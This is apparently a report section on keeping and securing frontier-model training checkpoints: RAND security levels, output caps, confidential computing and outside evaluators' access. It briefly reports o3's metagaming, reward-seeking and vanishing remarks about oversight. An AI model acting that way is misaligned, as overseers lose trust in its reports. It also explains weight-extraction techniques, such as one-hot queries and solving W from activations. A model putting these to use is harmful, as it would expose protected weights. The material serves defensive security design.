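*OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* describes a longer rerun that covered all 42,856 steps of fine-tuning for the 7B model, or about 45 billion tokens. The rerun saved 20 checkpoints, 500 steps apart at the start and nearly 5,000 apart at the end. The developers used an AI judge to compare the final checkpoint with Ai2's finished model on two sets of chat prompts, and considered the reproduction successful. This supports using the checkpoints to study general quality, but two models can give equally good answers and still differ in rarer behaviors.

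### A full history for a smaller model

A developer can also train a small model on the same data, put it through the same training stages and keep every checkpoint. For a model with 10 billion parameters, 154 checkpoints take up about 3 terabytes, one and a half times as much as a single checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. Training the small model on the same text would cost roughly 1% as much as training the trillion-parameter one. The small model's checkpoints could still reveal something about the training method, but a thief would gain little by running them if equally good open models exist.

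The small model avoids the biggest problem with public suites, which is that their data and post-training differ from the frontier model's, but it is still a different size and a different run. In the jailbreak study, the most effective template stayed the same between two pretraining runs with the same model size and data in only 27% of cases. The data had much more influence on how *often* a model failed to refuse, explaining about half of the variation between models. A small model is therefore better evidence about rates and the order of changes than about particular prompts or components.

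Training several small models gives a more accurate estimate of a recipe's average failure rate. The typical error was 3.4 percentage points with one model and 2.0 with three separately pretrained models.

### A plan for 143,000 steps

The table compares four ways to save checkpoints from a pretraining run the same length as Pythia's. "Late" means after the first 10% of the run, since earlier checkpoints are usually much less valuable to a thief.

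| Schedule | Checkpoints | Late checkpoints | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia's | 154 | 129 | 1,000 steps (0.7% of the run) |
| Doubling from step 1, plus the last step | 19 | 5 | 65,536 steps (46%) |
| Doubling to step 16,384, then about every 14,000 steps | 24 | 10 | About 14,070 steps (10%) |
| Last step only | 1 | 1 | 143,000 steps (100%) |

Doubling the step number between checkpoints saves storage but can make changes in the second half of the run expensive to find. Replaying from step 65,536 to step 131,072 would cost about 46% as much as the original training, or about $36 million for a run that cost $78 million, the figure RAND reports for GPT-4. A replay can stop once the change appears, so a change just after step 65,536 would be cheap to find, but nobody knows in advance where it will be.

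Adding five checkpoints reduces the longest replay from 46% to 10% of the run, or about $8 million. They are probably worth keeping for a developer that expects to study late pretraining, though they double the number of late checkpoints. If nobody would pay for the replay, the extra checkpoints only help show more precisely when changes occurred.

Replay reduces the number of runnable models a thief could find from 154 to 24, but it does not save disk space. For a trillion-parameter model, 24 checkpoints with their full training state take up 336 terabytes, slightly more than the 308 terabytes needed to store the weights alone for all 154. A replay creates more runnable models, so the team should delete those files when the study ends.

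Post-training needs its own checkpoint allowance. The team could keep one checkpoint from the end of each of mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, plus four from RL, the same number the o3 study of reward-seeking used. Up to five triggered saves would bring the total to at most 36 checkpoints. The next table shows which questions about pretraining researchers could answer with each approach.

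| Question | Measurements every 500 steps | 19 checkpoints, weights only | 24 checkpoints with full training state | All checkpoints of a small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did an expected skill appear? | To within 500 steps | To within a factor of 2 | To within a factor of 2 early on, then 10% of the run | Perhaps the order, but not the date |
| When did an unexpected skill appear? | No answer, unless stored transcripts or activations show it | To within a factor of 2 | As above, or more exactly after a replay | Perhaps the order, but not the date |
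| Which features changed late in pretraining? | Only the monitored ones | Yes, across wide gaps | Yes, across narrower gaps | Only for the small model |
| Did performance dip briefly? | Yes, if the team measured it | Usually no answer | Yes, after a replay | Only for the small model |
| What would different data have done? | No answer | Only roughly | Yes, after retraining | Only for the small model |

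Researchers can also test the plan on the small model by answering a question with all 154 of its checkpoints, then again with only the 24 that the plan would have kept. If the answers differ, the plan keeps too few checkpoints for that kind of question, and the team can change it before the frontier run starts.

During the frontier run, the clearest warning that checkpoints are too far apart is a measurement that changes sharply between two saves. The team should keep the recovery checkpoints from that interval while they still exist. If the earliest checkpoint of a stage already shows the behaviour, the schedule started too late. If several changes first appear in the same checkpoint, the saves are too far apart to show their order. A conclusion that reverses when researchers leave out one checkpoint needs more evidence.

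## Giving a developer's own researchers access without letting them copy the weights

A developer's researchers have to open its checkpoints to study them. Popular software for interpretability and debugging loads the whole model into a program that the researcher controls, so that the researcher can read or change the activations at any layer. The researcher can also use that program to save the weights to a file with a line or two of code. RAND says these workflows give full access to the weights and therefore fail its rules for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

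The rules allow the research, but every route to every copy of the weights must have at least one constraint that makes copying hard. RAND suggests three such routes, which it calls permitted interfaces. Security teams may reject any of them as too weak or add others. Two of the three would allow the usual software, as long as it runs somewhere the weights cannot easily leave.

### Three permitted interfaces

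The most restrictive interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and considers hard to abuse. For ordinary use, it takes text and returns tokens or logits. For trusted researchers, RAND describes a forward function and a backward function. The forward function takes embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens inside the model, and returns the final layer's outputs. The researcher uses these outputs to calculate a loss and its gradient at the final layer. The backward function takes that gradient and returns the gradient for the inputs, which shows how a small change to each input vector would change the loss.

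With these two functions, researchers can test the behaviour of every checkpoint, exaggerate the difference between two snapshots using their logits, and find which words in a prompt most affected an answer. RAND also proposes using them for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. But the backward function returns no gradients for the weights, so on its own it could train only something attached to the model, such as a learned prompt. Neither function returns anything from the middle layers, so researchers can't use probes, sparse autoencoders, crosscoders or suppression experiments.

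The developer can add functions for these, such as one that applies a stored probe at a chosen layer and returns a single score. Each addition needs careful review, because a function that looks harmless can reveal the weights if someone calls it often enough. RAND's examples include a function that reads a single weight by its index and one that accepts any loss the researcher writes, since the researcher could define the "loss" as the value of one weight.

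Researchers can also recover weights from activations. Suppose a function takes any vector *x* and returns *Wx*, where *W* is a layer's weight matrix. If *x* has a 1 in position *j* and zeros everywhere else, the result is column *j* of *W*. For a square matrix of width 8,192, a researcher could recover all 67 million weights with 8,192 calls. A function that lets researchers insert activations should therefore return text or a coarse score instead of the next layer's raw output.

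A more flexible option is to let researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but strictly limit how much data can leave it. Researchers upload code and data through a one-way connection and receive results through a separate one that enforces the limit. They can train an autoencoder, fine-tune a checkpoint or trace gradients through the weights, because the large intermediate files stay on the server.

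The last option is an isolated network. Researchers work on computers with no outside connection, with USB and Bluetooth disabled, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. Inside, they can run any code and look at as much output as they want. Security depends on people being able to take out only a little information in memory or on paper. This setup suits exploratory work, where a researcher changes the experiment every few minutes and looks through raw data. But it is expensive and hard to scale, and RAND warns that it may become harder to ensure nobody is carrying a digital device.

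| Interface | Checkpoint research it allows | What it prevents | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Behavioural tests, logit comparisons and any analysis with its own reviewed function | Any analysis that nobody has reviewed yet | None given |
| Any code, limited output | Nearly everything | Exporting activations, dictionaries or many transcripts | 100 |
| Isolated network | Nearly everything, including browsing raw data | Working remotely and taking files away | 50 |

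Copying the weights requires a separate permission, which at most 20 people can hold. Under SL3, people must also renew their access periodically, and two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Security staff must review sensitive actions beforehand, which RAND admits may cause a significant delay.

### Making the output limits consistent

RAND suggests limiting total output to, for example, less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. For a model with 1 terabyte of weights (500 billion parameters at 16 bits each), that is 10 gigabytes. RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Fifty accounts could output 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the 10-gigabyte limit, and even one researcher's 12 gigabytes would exceed it. If all 100 people allowed to use this interface had the same quota, they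 could take out 1.2 terabytes a year, which is more than the whole model.

The hourly figure doesn't fit either. In RAND's example, the server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, and the argument for a tight limit is that a person cannot read more than about 100 bits a second. But 400 kilobytes an hour is about 111 bytes a second, or nearly 900 bits. A limit of 100 bits a second would be 45 kilobytes an hour, so the report may have confused bits with bytes. At 400 kilobytes an hour, the server could also return only 0.29 gigabytes in a month, so nobody could use up a 1-gigabyte quota.

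A thief would not need the full terabyte, because keeping only 4 bits per weight would reduce it to 250 gigabytes. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the 250 gigabytes is about 63 gigabytes. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory, which here means 100 gigabytes or less.

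The table shows how long a thief would need to take 100 gigabytes under different limits, if the thief could use the entire allowance.

| Limit for a 1 TB model | Total per year | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the useful size | 1 GB | 100 years |
| One connection at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 29 years |
| 50 people reading full-time at 100 bits a second | 4.3 GB | 23 years |
| 1% of the full size | 10 GB | 10 years |
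| SL4 hardware cap, 5% of the full size | 50 GB | 2 years |
| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 2 months |
| SL5 isolated network, 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 2 months |

The 1-gigabyte quotas work reasonably well against one dishonest researcher, who would need more than eight years. They fail against an intruder who has taken over all 50 accounts. To prevent this, the developer can set the total first and then divide it:

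$$q=\frac{f\,S}{12\,k\,n}$$

Here *q* is the monthly quota per account, *f* is the share of the weights that may leave in a year, *S* is the size of the weights, *k* is the discount for what a thief could leave behind, and *n* is the number of accounts. With *f* = 0.01, *S* = 1 terabyte and *n* = 50, the quota is 17 megabytes a month without the discount (*k* = 1) and 1.7 megabytes with it (*k* = 10).

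The stricter number may be too low for people who need to read what a model wrote. Someone reading at 100 bits a second for eight hours a day, 20 days a month, would take in 7.2 megabytes. For 50 people, that adds up to 4.3 gigabytes a year, and a thief who controlled every account would need 23 years to copy the weights. A frontier model is very unlikely to be worth stealing for that long, so 7.2 megabytes a month per person seems a sensible starting point for a model of this size. The connection itself should enforce the yearly total for all accounts, because an attacker might create new accounts or reset their quotas.

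### One allowance for all checkpoints

A developer that stores 24 checkpoints of this model has 24 terabytes of weights. If it limited output to 1% of the archive per year, 240 gigabytes could leave, which is almost a complete copy of one checkpoint at 4 bits per weight. With 154 checkpoints, 1.54 terabytes could leave. Keeping more checkpoints would make each of them easier to steal. The developer should calculate the limit from the size of one checkpoint and apply it to the combined output from all of them.

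A separate 1% limit for each checkpoint would have the same weakness. Late checkpoints from the same run have similar weights, so a thief might be able to take a different part from each and assemble a working model. This is an inference, but developers do merge the weights of related models successfully, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, so it would be unwise to assume the assembled model would fail.

The same allowance should cover models that researchers fine-tune from a checkpoint. Some fine-tuning methods store only a small set of extra weights, which could fit within the limit. To a thief who already has the base model, those weights could be almost as useful as the full fine-tuned model. A volume limit cannot stop someone from copying them out, so someone also has to check what the files contain. At SL3, RAND requires both automatic anomaly detection and manual checks on samples of the data going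 in and out.

### Running the analysis beside the weights

At 16 bits per number, a model with a width of 8,192 produces 16 kilobytes of activations per token in each layer. One gigabyte therefore holds one layer's activations for about 61,000 tokens from a single checkpoint, or about 120 prompts of 500 tokens. That is far too little to train a sparse autoencoder, and no reasonable increase in the quota would make it enough.

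The analysis results are much smaller. The table compares the sizes of several files with the monthly quota of 7.2 megabytes, counting 4 bytes per summary number and about 4 bytes per token of text.

| File | Size | Share of one month's quota |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of 144 fine-tuned models on 14 evaluations | 8 KB | 0.1% |
| 100 summary numbers for each of 154 checkpoints | 62 KB | 0.9% |
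| 1,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens | 8 MB | 111% |
| One layer's activations for a 500-token prompt | 8.2 MB | 114% |
| A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features | 2.1 GB | About 25 years of quotas |

The first row matches the coding-style experiment on o3, whose success rates would have fitted in a short email.

The analysis should therefore run on the machines that hold the weights. A researcher uploads a script and a set of prompts. The script runs each checkpoint, stores the activations on the server, and trains whatever probe or autoencoder the study needs. It then exports a short table and deletes the activations. The developer has to provide enough storage and computing power for this inside the secure environment, or researchers will keep asking for exceptions. Researchers can export measurements taken during training the same way.

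Researchers should also choose carefully which summaries to export, because an average can hide the most interesting part of a result. In the OLMo 2 experiment with random rewards, four of eight runs produced most of the average gain at one checkpoint. Exporting all eight results instead of their average would take 28 more bytes. Exporting images wastes the quota. A saved plot can easily take 100 kilobytes, while the 154 values behind it take about 600 bytes, and the researcher can draw the plot outside. RAND expects that developers will need new tools to send data efficiently and to stop people from using up their quotas by accident.

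Transcripts are the hardest case, because reading them on a screen outside the server also uses the quota. A second model can read them inside the server and export only those a person should see, much as Anthropic already filters transcripts from training. But a filter can miss changes such as o3's shifting vocabulary, which researchers found only through extensive manual reading. The isolated room is better for studies that need this kind of reading.

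### Confidential computing

Encryption can protect weights in storage and as they move between machines. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine at that point may be able to read them. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read.

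In RAND's version, the trusted environment generates an encryption key that never leaves it, and the developer encrypts the weights with that key. The environment runs only code that the developer has audited and signed. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answer. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that this was an important next step, although in mid-2024 they did not consider the technology ready for production. RAND includes this measure at SL4 and above.

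Confidential computing protects the weights well against an intruder who has taken over the server. It protects them much less against a dishonest researcher who is allowed to run any code inside the trusted environment, because that code can read the decrypted weights. It therefore works best when researchers can run only functions that the developer has reviewed and signed. A developer could sign a function that suppresses a chosen feature and returns the model's answer, but not an analysis that a researcher rewrites after every result. Where researchers can run any code, the developer still has to rely on the output limit to prevent theft.

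In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found security gaps in the available chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted environment in the computer's main processor rather than on the AI chip itself. Commercial products also aren't designed to stop physical attacks.

The chips also have no defence against *composition attacks*, in which someone combines approved operations to extract data, as in the matrix example above. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible solutions. The chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the developer could combine several operations into one block of code and verify that no block, alone or combined with others, can leak the weights. Whether either would be practical for interpretability is an open question,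 because researchers often want to change the operations from one experiment to the next. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them early.

### What SL4 and SL5 would change

At SL4, which should stop most operations by state-backed groups, hardware such as a cable with limited bandwidth enforces the output limit. The limit of 5% a year covers every connection to the protected system, including those that serve the public, so it isn't necessarily looser than the 1% limit at SL3. Since each protected system has its own limit, a developer could set a much lower one for the system used for research.

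The other SL4 rules would affect researchers more. Every outside connection has to go through simple, specialized hardware that accepts only requests to run the model and, if necessary, to train it. Read strictly, this rule would stop researchers from uploading their own analysis code from their desks, so flexible work would have to move inside the protected area. Any change to the software that provides access to the weights would have to wait at least 24 hours for review. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the security review because they depend on so much other software, and RAND expects securing or replacing them to take very significant effort.

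At SL5, RAND expects training and at least some interpretability research to happen on a completely isolated network, with nobody working alone. Up to 50 gigabytes of data may leave the network each month, a limit far too loose to protect a 1-terabyte model by itself. But several people must review and approve each transfer, transfers should be rare, and no storage device used for a transfer may hold more than a hundredth of the weights. The alternative is a sealed device that supports only running and fine-tuning the model. No such device existed when RAND wrote, and it would allow very little interpretability research.

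The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, the isolated systems that hold the most sensitive weights. It also requires a physical cap on how much data can leave an enclave, but does not yet give a number because the limit depends on the size of the model and the expected attackers. This approach assumes that the weights are much larger than any output researchers need, so developers will need a different defence if much smaller future models become dangerous.

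Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Model diffing needs both checkpoints in the same place, so if a developer split its checkpoint archive between two enclaves, researchers would have to wait for someone to carry a checkpoint across before they could compare checkpoints from different enclaves.

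The draft suggests saving bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave before they leave. Aggregating the results would work well for most checkpoint studies. The draft also suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers, but that would remove the data needed for any study of how the reasoning changed during training. Such studies would have to run entirely inside the enclave.

Outside the enclaves, on the broader SL5 network, researchers can work with less dangerous models and run new code in confined environments without a full human review. A team could write and debug its analysis there on a small model trained on the same data, then submit the finished script for testing and signing. The enclaves are only for models above capability thresholds that the developer sets. An early checkpoint that still tests well below those thresholds after some further training could perhaps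 stay outside too.

No developer has to follow the draft. The group behind it, the SL5 Task Force, says on an undated page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that it aims to let American AI companies switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. According to *Guy*, MATS's profile of one of its researchers, the group is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

### What Anthropic has published about its own limits

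Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls the company introduced for Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Anthropic also introduced preliminary limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold weights, but did not publish the numbers. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its network would find it very hard to take the weights before anyone noticed. For this work, Anthropic had already had to learn which data normally leaves its systems, which also helps it detect attacks. It described the limits as a step towards isolated networks, in case those become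 necessary.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 standard covers theft by employees who have no access to systems that process weights. It excludes theft by anyone who has such access or can request it for a limited time, which would include most people who study checkpoints. Requiring a second person's approval still makes theft harder for them. RAND's SL3, despite its similar name, is a different standard and is meant to stop insiders.

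In February 2026, Anthropic set out to test how research would work under much stricter rules. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists two of the possible projects, a "mock secure research environment" and a study of whether the company could use confidential computing throughout model development. In April, Anthropic chose the research environment and a method for verifying which weights produced an output.

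Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says that by May, early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had nevertheless built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It did not publish the results, and it gave physical security less attention. Anthropic plans to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. This is easier than moving research, because a system that only answers requests can run the same code for a long time.

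Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. For checkpoint research, such records could show who opened which checkpoint, what code they ran and how much data they took out.

An interface that prevents people from copying the weights does not prevent them from misusing the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and used the models for purposes outside their assigned work. One of the models was Claude Mythos Preview, which was available this way for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological content. Nobody took any weights. Someone with access to a helpful-only checkpoint could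 misuse it in a similar way. Under RAND's SL3 rules, highly capable models should therefore have no separate interface that bypasses monitoring and safeguards. A developer that needs helpful-only checkpoints for testing should at least log and review every request to them.

### Whether the limits slow safety research

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work. Others thought they would be ineffective, and that making them effective would severely harm legitimate work.

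The case against strict limits is strongest for exploratory research. A training run can use the same code for weeks, so a day of review barely delays it. An interpretability researcher may write 20 short scripts in an afternoon, and if each needs testing and a signature, the same work could take a month. The same rule would slow safety researchers far more than the people making the model more capable. Safety findings could then arrive after the release they were supposed to inform. If approved tools are much worse than ordinary ones, researchers may also look for ways around the rules, which would weaken security.

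Supporters of the limits can reply that this is mainly an argument against code signing and bans on interactive work, and a cap on output requires neither. Under RAND's SL3 rules, a researcher can run 20 scripts in an afternoon and see each result immediately, as long as the results are small. Most of the checkpoint studies described so far produce small tables of rates, scores or feature strengths. Researchers can also do their early exploration on public checkpoints, where none of these limits apply.

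The reply is convincing for studies that compare skills, features or failure rates across checkpoints. It is less convincing for studies that depend on reading thousands of transcripts, and it helps little at SL5, where the ban on interactive coding would apply to every study of the most sensitive weights. A developer could reasonably introduce output limits now, give a few exploratory projects an isolated room, and require signed code for all research only when it expects attacks by the most capable states. But SL5 systems take years to build, so the developer would have to prepare for the stricter rules long before using them.

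Better evidence would be easy to get. A team could ask several researchers to repeat a finished study of Olmo 3's public checkpoints, some with ordinary tools, some with a cap of 7.2 megabytes a month, and some with a day's wait for every new script. Comparing how long each group took and what it missed would show how much each rule hinders the research. Because the checkpoints are public, the experiment would put no secret weights at risk.

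## Admitting outside evaluators and academic researchers

A developer's employees have a stake in what they find, and nobody else can repeat their checkpoint studies. Outside evaluators and academics could check this work independently, but a developer has less control over them than over its own staff. Outsiders may use their own computers or also work for a competitor, and they usually want to publish.

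### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outsiders' access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it. At AL1, or black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the model's answers. AL2, or grey-box access, adds fine-tuning and some of the numbers the model uses to produce its answers. AL3, or white-box access, adds access to the model's internals.

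Checkpoints from different stages of training belong to AL1, since people can prompt a checkpoint without seeing inside it. Charnock and colleagues do not match the levels to research on training, so the last column below is inferred from what each kind of study uses.

| Level | What evaluators get | Checkpoint studies it permits |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and chains of thought from checkpoints and helpful-only versions, with safety filters on or off | Dating a skill or habit; following changes in written reasoning |
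| AL2 | Log-probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data | Exaggerating the difference between two snapshots; changing a checkpoint's beliefs by fine-tuning |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with any loss function | Model diffing, probes, suppressing features, new RL runs from a checkpoint |

OpenAI could have learned much of what it did about metagaming in o3 with AL1 access, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya mostly worked from the model's written reasoning and actions. The o3 experiments on reward-seeking would have needed AL2, as would exaggerating the difference between two snapshots. That method uses logits, but log-probabilities would also work if the service returned them for the whole vocabulary, not only for the likeliest few tokens. A log-probability is a logit minus a number that is the same for every possible next token, and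 this number cancels out when the software converts the scores back into probabilities.

Some studies need more access than AL3 provides. Repeating part of a run with different data requires the optimizer state and the exact data order, which none of the levels includes. The levels are also defined a little inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues count logits and some activations as grey-box in their overview, but their detailed list for AL2 has only log-probabilities, so two parties who agree on "AL2" could expect different access.

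Charnock and colleagues allow at least 20 business days for an evaluation at AL1 or AL2, and longer at AL3, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is very little time to compare several checkpoints. But a study of old checkpoints doesn't have to meet a release date, so it can start after the launch, when the developer's staff may also have more time to help.

### The argument over black-box audits

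In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that prompting a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and their results depend on which prompts they think of. A backdoor triggered by a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10¹⁶ possible triggers, far too many to find by guessing. Evaluators who know nothing about a model's design may also misjudge why it gave an answer. With white-box access, they can use gradients to search for dangerous inputs, change activations directly, or fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities.

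Charnock and colleagues cite several studies of open models in which such methods found harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. Casper is a co-author, so the two papers are not independent. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, so nobody yet knows how much it would add there.

The best example for checkpoints is still o3's log test. An outsider with AL1 could have discovered that o3's written remarks about oversight nearly vanished before release, but would have needed AL3 to check whether the internal reasoning behind them had vanished too.

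Developers object that deeper access gives away secrets. Log-probabilities, for instance, can reveal a model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. The final layer computes

$$\text{logits}=Wh$$

where *h* is a list of *d* numbers and *W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary and *d* columns. Every set of logits is therefore a combination of the same *d* columns. Someone who collects more than *d* sets and counts how many are independent of one another learns *d*. The width stays the same throughout training, so access to twenty checkpoints reveals no more about it than access to one.

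Other objections concern the evaluators and the staff who supervise them. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. An evaluator could also deliberately use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, or accidentally lose a file of working jailbreaks. Evaluators' own security is another concern. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced security changes to its environment for testing dangerous capabilities and said that work remained. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff whom the developer may need for other work.

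Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage these risks with software interfaces, contracts and methods from other industries, and that AL2 is already feasible. This seems right for studies that return small tables of results. The objections are stronger when evaluators want raw activations or unrestricted fine-tuning, because the safeguards for these have been tested much less.

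### The RUSI taskforce's ratings

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to map the risks of each kind of access. Their report comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and had Google's support. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in total, including staff of frontier developers.

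The report rates a risk as high if an attack would be much harder without that type of access, medium if the access helps but is not the main route, and low if the access contributes only indirectly. The table shows three of the access types and some recommended controls.

| Risk | Prompting | Reading internals | Modifying internals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Secure enclaves, no exports |
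| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Low | Medium | Not rated | Interfaces limited to the agreed task |
| Model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor | Not rated | Not rated | High | None listed |
| Jailbreak or other safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Isolated fine-tuning, limited time for attacks |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Training, tools that detect data leaks |
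| Credential compromise (stolen logins) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Hardware security keys |
| Access persistence (access that outlasts the project) | Medium | Not rated | High | Logins that expire automatically |

Hurel and colleagues treat "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of these seven risks. They rate it medium for reading a model's internals and high for modifying them. All the ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative.

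The list of controls oddly leaves out model manipulation, although the report describes modifying internals as the riskiest type of access. Manipulation is dangerous mainly because the change reaches later users, so the risk is fairly easy to contain for stored checkpoints. A developer can keep the stored file read-only and give the outsider a temporary copy, though this adds another runnable model to guard until the copy is deleted at the end of the study.

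According to a RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues, evaluations before release typically take place "on development checkpoints". In that sense, outsiders already study intermediate checkpoints. In November 2025, for example, the UK AI Security Institute published alignment tests that included a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. But testing one recent snapshot to judge a coming release is different from comparing a series of checkpoints to learn how a behaviour developed, which the report does not discuss.

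Even the first kind depends on the developer's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Five practical arrangements

| Arrangement | Can the outsider copy the weights? | Can the developer see the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the outsider's code | Not if the developer checks the code and output | Yes |
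| The outsider works on the developer's premises or systems | Only by getting around the controls | Usually |
| A hosted service returns activations | Not if it limits the volume | Usually |
| Both sides use a secure enclave | Not if the hardware and approved code are sound | The code, but not the prompts |
| The developer hands over the weights | Yes | No |

*The developer runs the outsider's code.* Apollo Research's part in the reward-seeking study of o3 came close to this arrangement. The outsider needs no account on the developer's systems, but has to trust the developer to use the right checkpoint and return every result. Each bug also requires another exchange of messages. Debugging the code on an open model such as Olmo 3 first would avoid many of these delays.

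*Working on the developer's premises or systems* is better for exploratory research. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorting visitors, giving them accounts that expire automatically, and banning wireless connections on their devices. The output limits and isolated networks that protect weights from employees can also protect them from visitors. The drawback is that the developer can watch what visitors look for.

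Researchers can already study the internals of public models through hosted services. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes one. A researcher writes code specifying which internal values to read or change. The NNsight software turns this code into a graph of operations, which the NDIF servers run alongside the model before returning the requested values. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon also works on remote models, but it lets researchers run arbitrary code. A graph would be easier to police for a secret checkpoint, because the server could reject any operation not on an approved list.

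NDIF's models are open-weight, so their weights need no protection. With a secret model, returned activations could give the weights away even if the researcher sends only ordinary text. Suppose the service returns the values going into and coming out of a weight matrix *W* of width 8,192. If the researcher collects 8,192 suitable tokens and arranges their inputs as the columns of *X* and their outputs as the columns of *Y*, then

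$$Y=WX,\qquad W=YX^{-1}$$

At 16 bits per number, this attack exports about 268 megabytes to recover a 134-megabyte matrix. A limit on export volume therefore still works, though outsiders, like employees, would have to train any sparse autoencoder on the server.

*Secure enclaves*, used here as another name for the trusted execution environments of confidential computing, can also keep the outsider's tests secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and AISI. Each side put its real files on its own server, along with mock files in the same format. A researcher used the mock files to write the evaluation, then submitted the code. Both sides reviewed and signed the code, and could check a cryptographic report that the enclave was running the expected software. The real files then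 went to the enclave encrypted. The enclave ran the code, sent the results to the authorized researcher and shut down.

The trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset, so it put no real secrets at risk. Agreeing on the job and running it took 28 minutes, of which the computation took 71 seconds. At that pace, separate approvals for 24 checkpoints would take almost 11 hours, so approving one script for the whole list would make sense. Trask and colleagues also left some security problems unsolved. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, and large groups of chips might leak information through the timing of their communication.

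The method has since worked on a proprietary model. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that outsiders had tested a Gemini Flash Lite model with confidential questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses. Hiding the prompts matters for a series of checkpoints because a developer that has seen the test questions could train later models on them, on purpose or by accident.

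An enclave could also help outsiders verify which checkpoint they are studying. If the developer publishes a hash of each checkpoint when it saves the file, the approved code can recompute the hash inside the enclave. A match would show that the file had not changed since, but not that the developer had described the checkpoint's training correctly.

Handing over the weights gives researchers the most freedom but leaves the developer with the least control. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Hurel and colleagues report that Meta did not restrict access to the underlying model, and the complete weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. They classify the leak as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protections.

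Stricter vetting might not have been enough. If each of 1,000 recipients independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. The developer also cannot undo a handover. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers cannot monitor downloaded models and have less power to revoke access to them. The arrangement is therefore reasonable only for a checkpoint that would be no more dangerous than existing public models, even after some further training.

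### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to request access to models, began on 2 August 2026.

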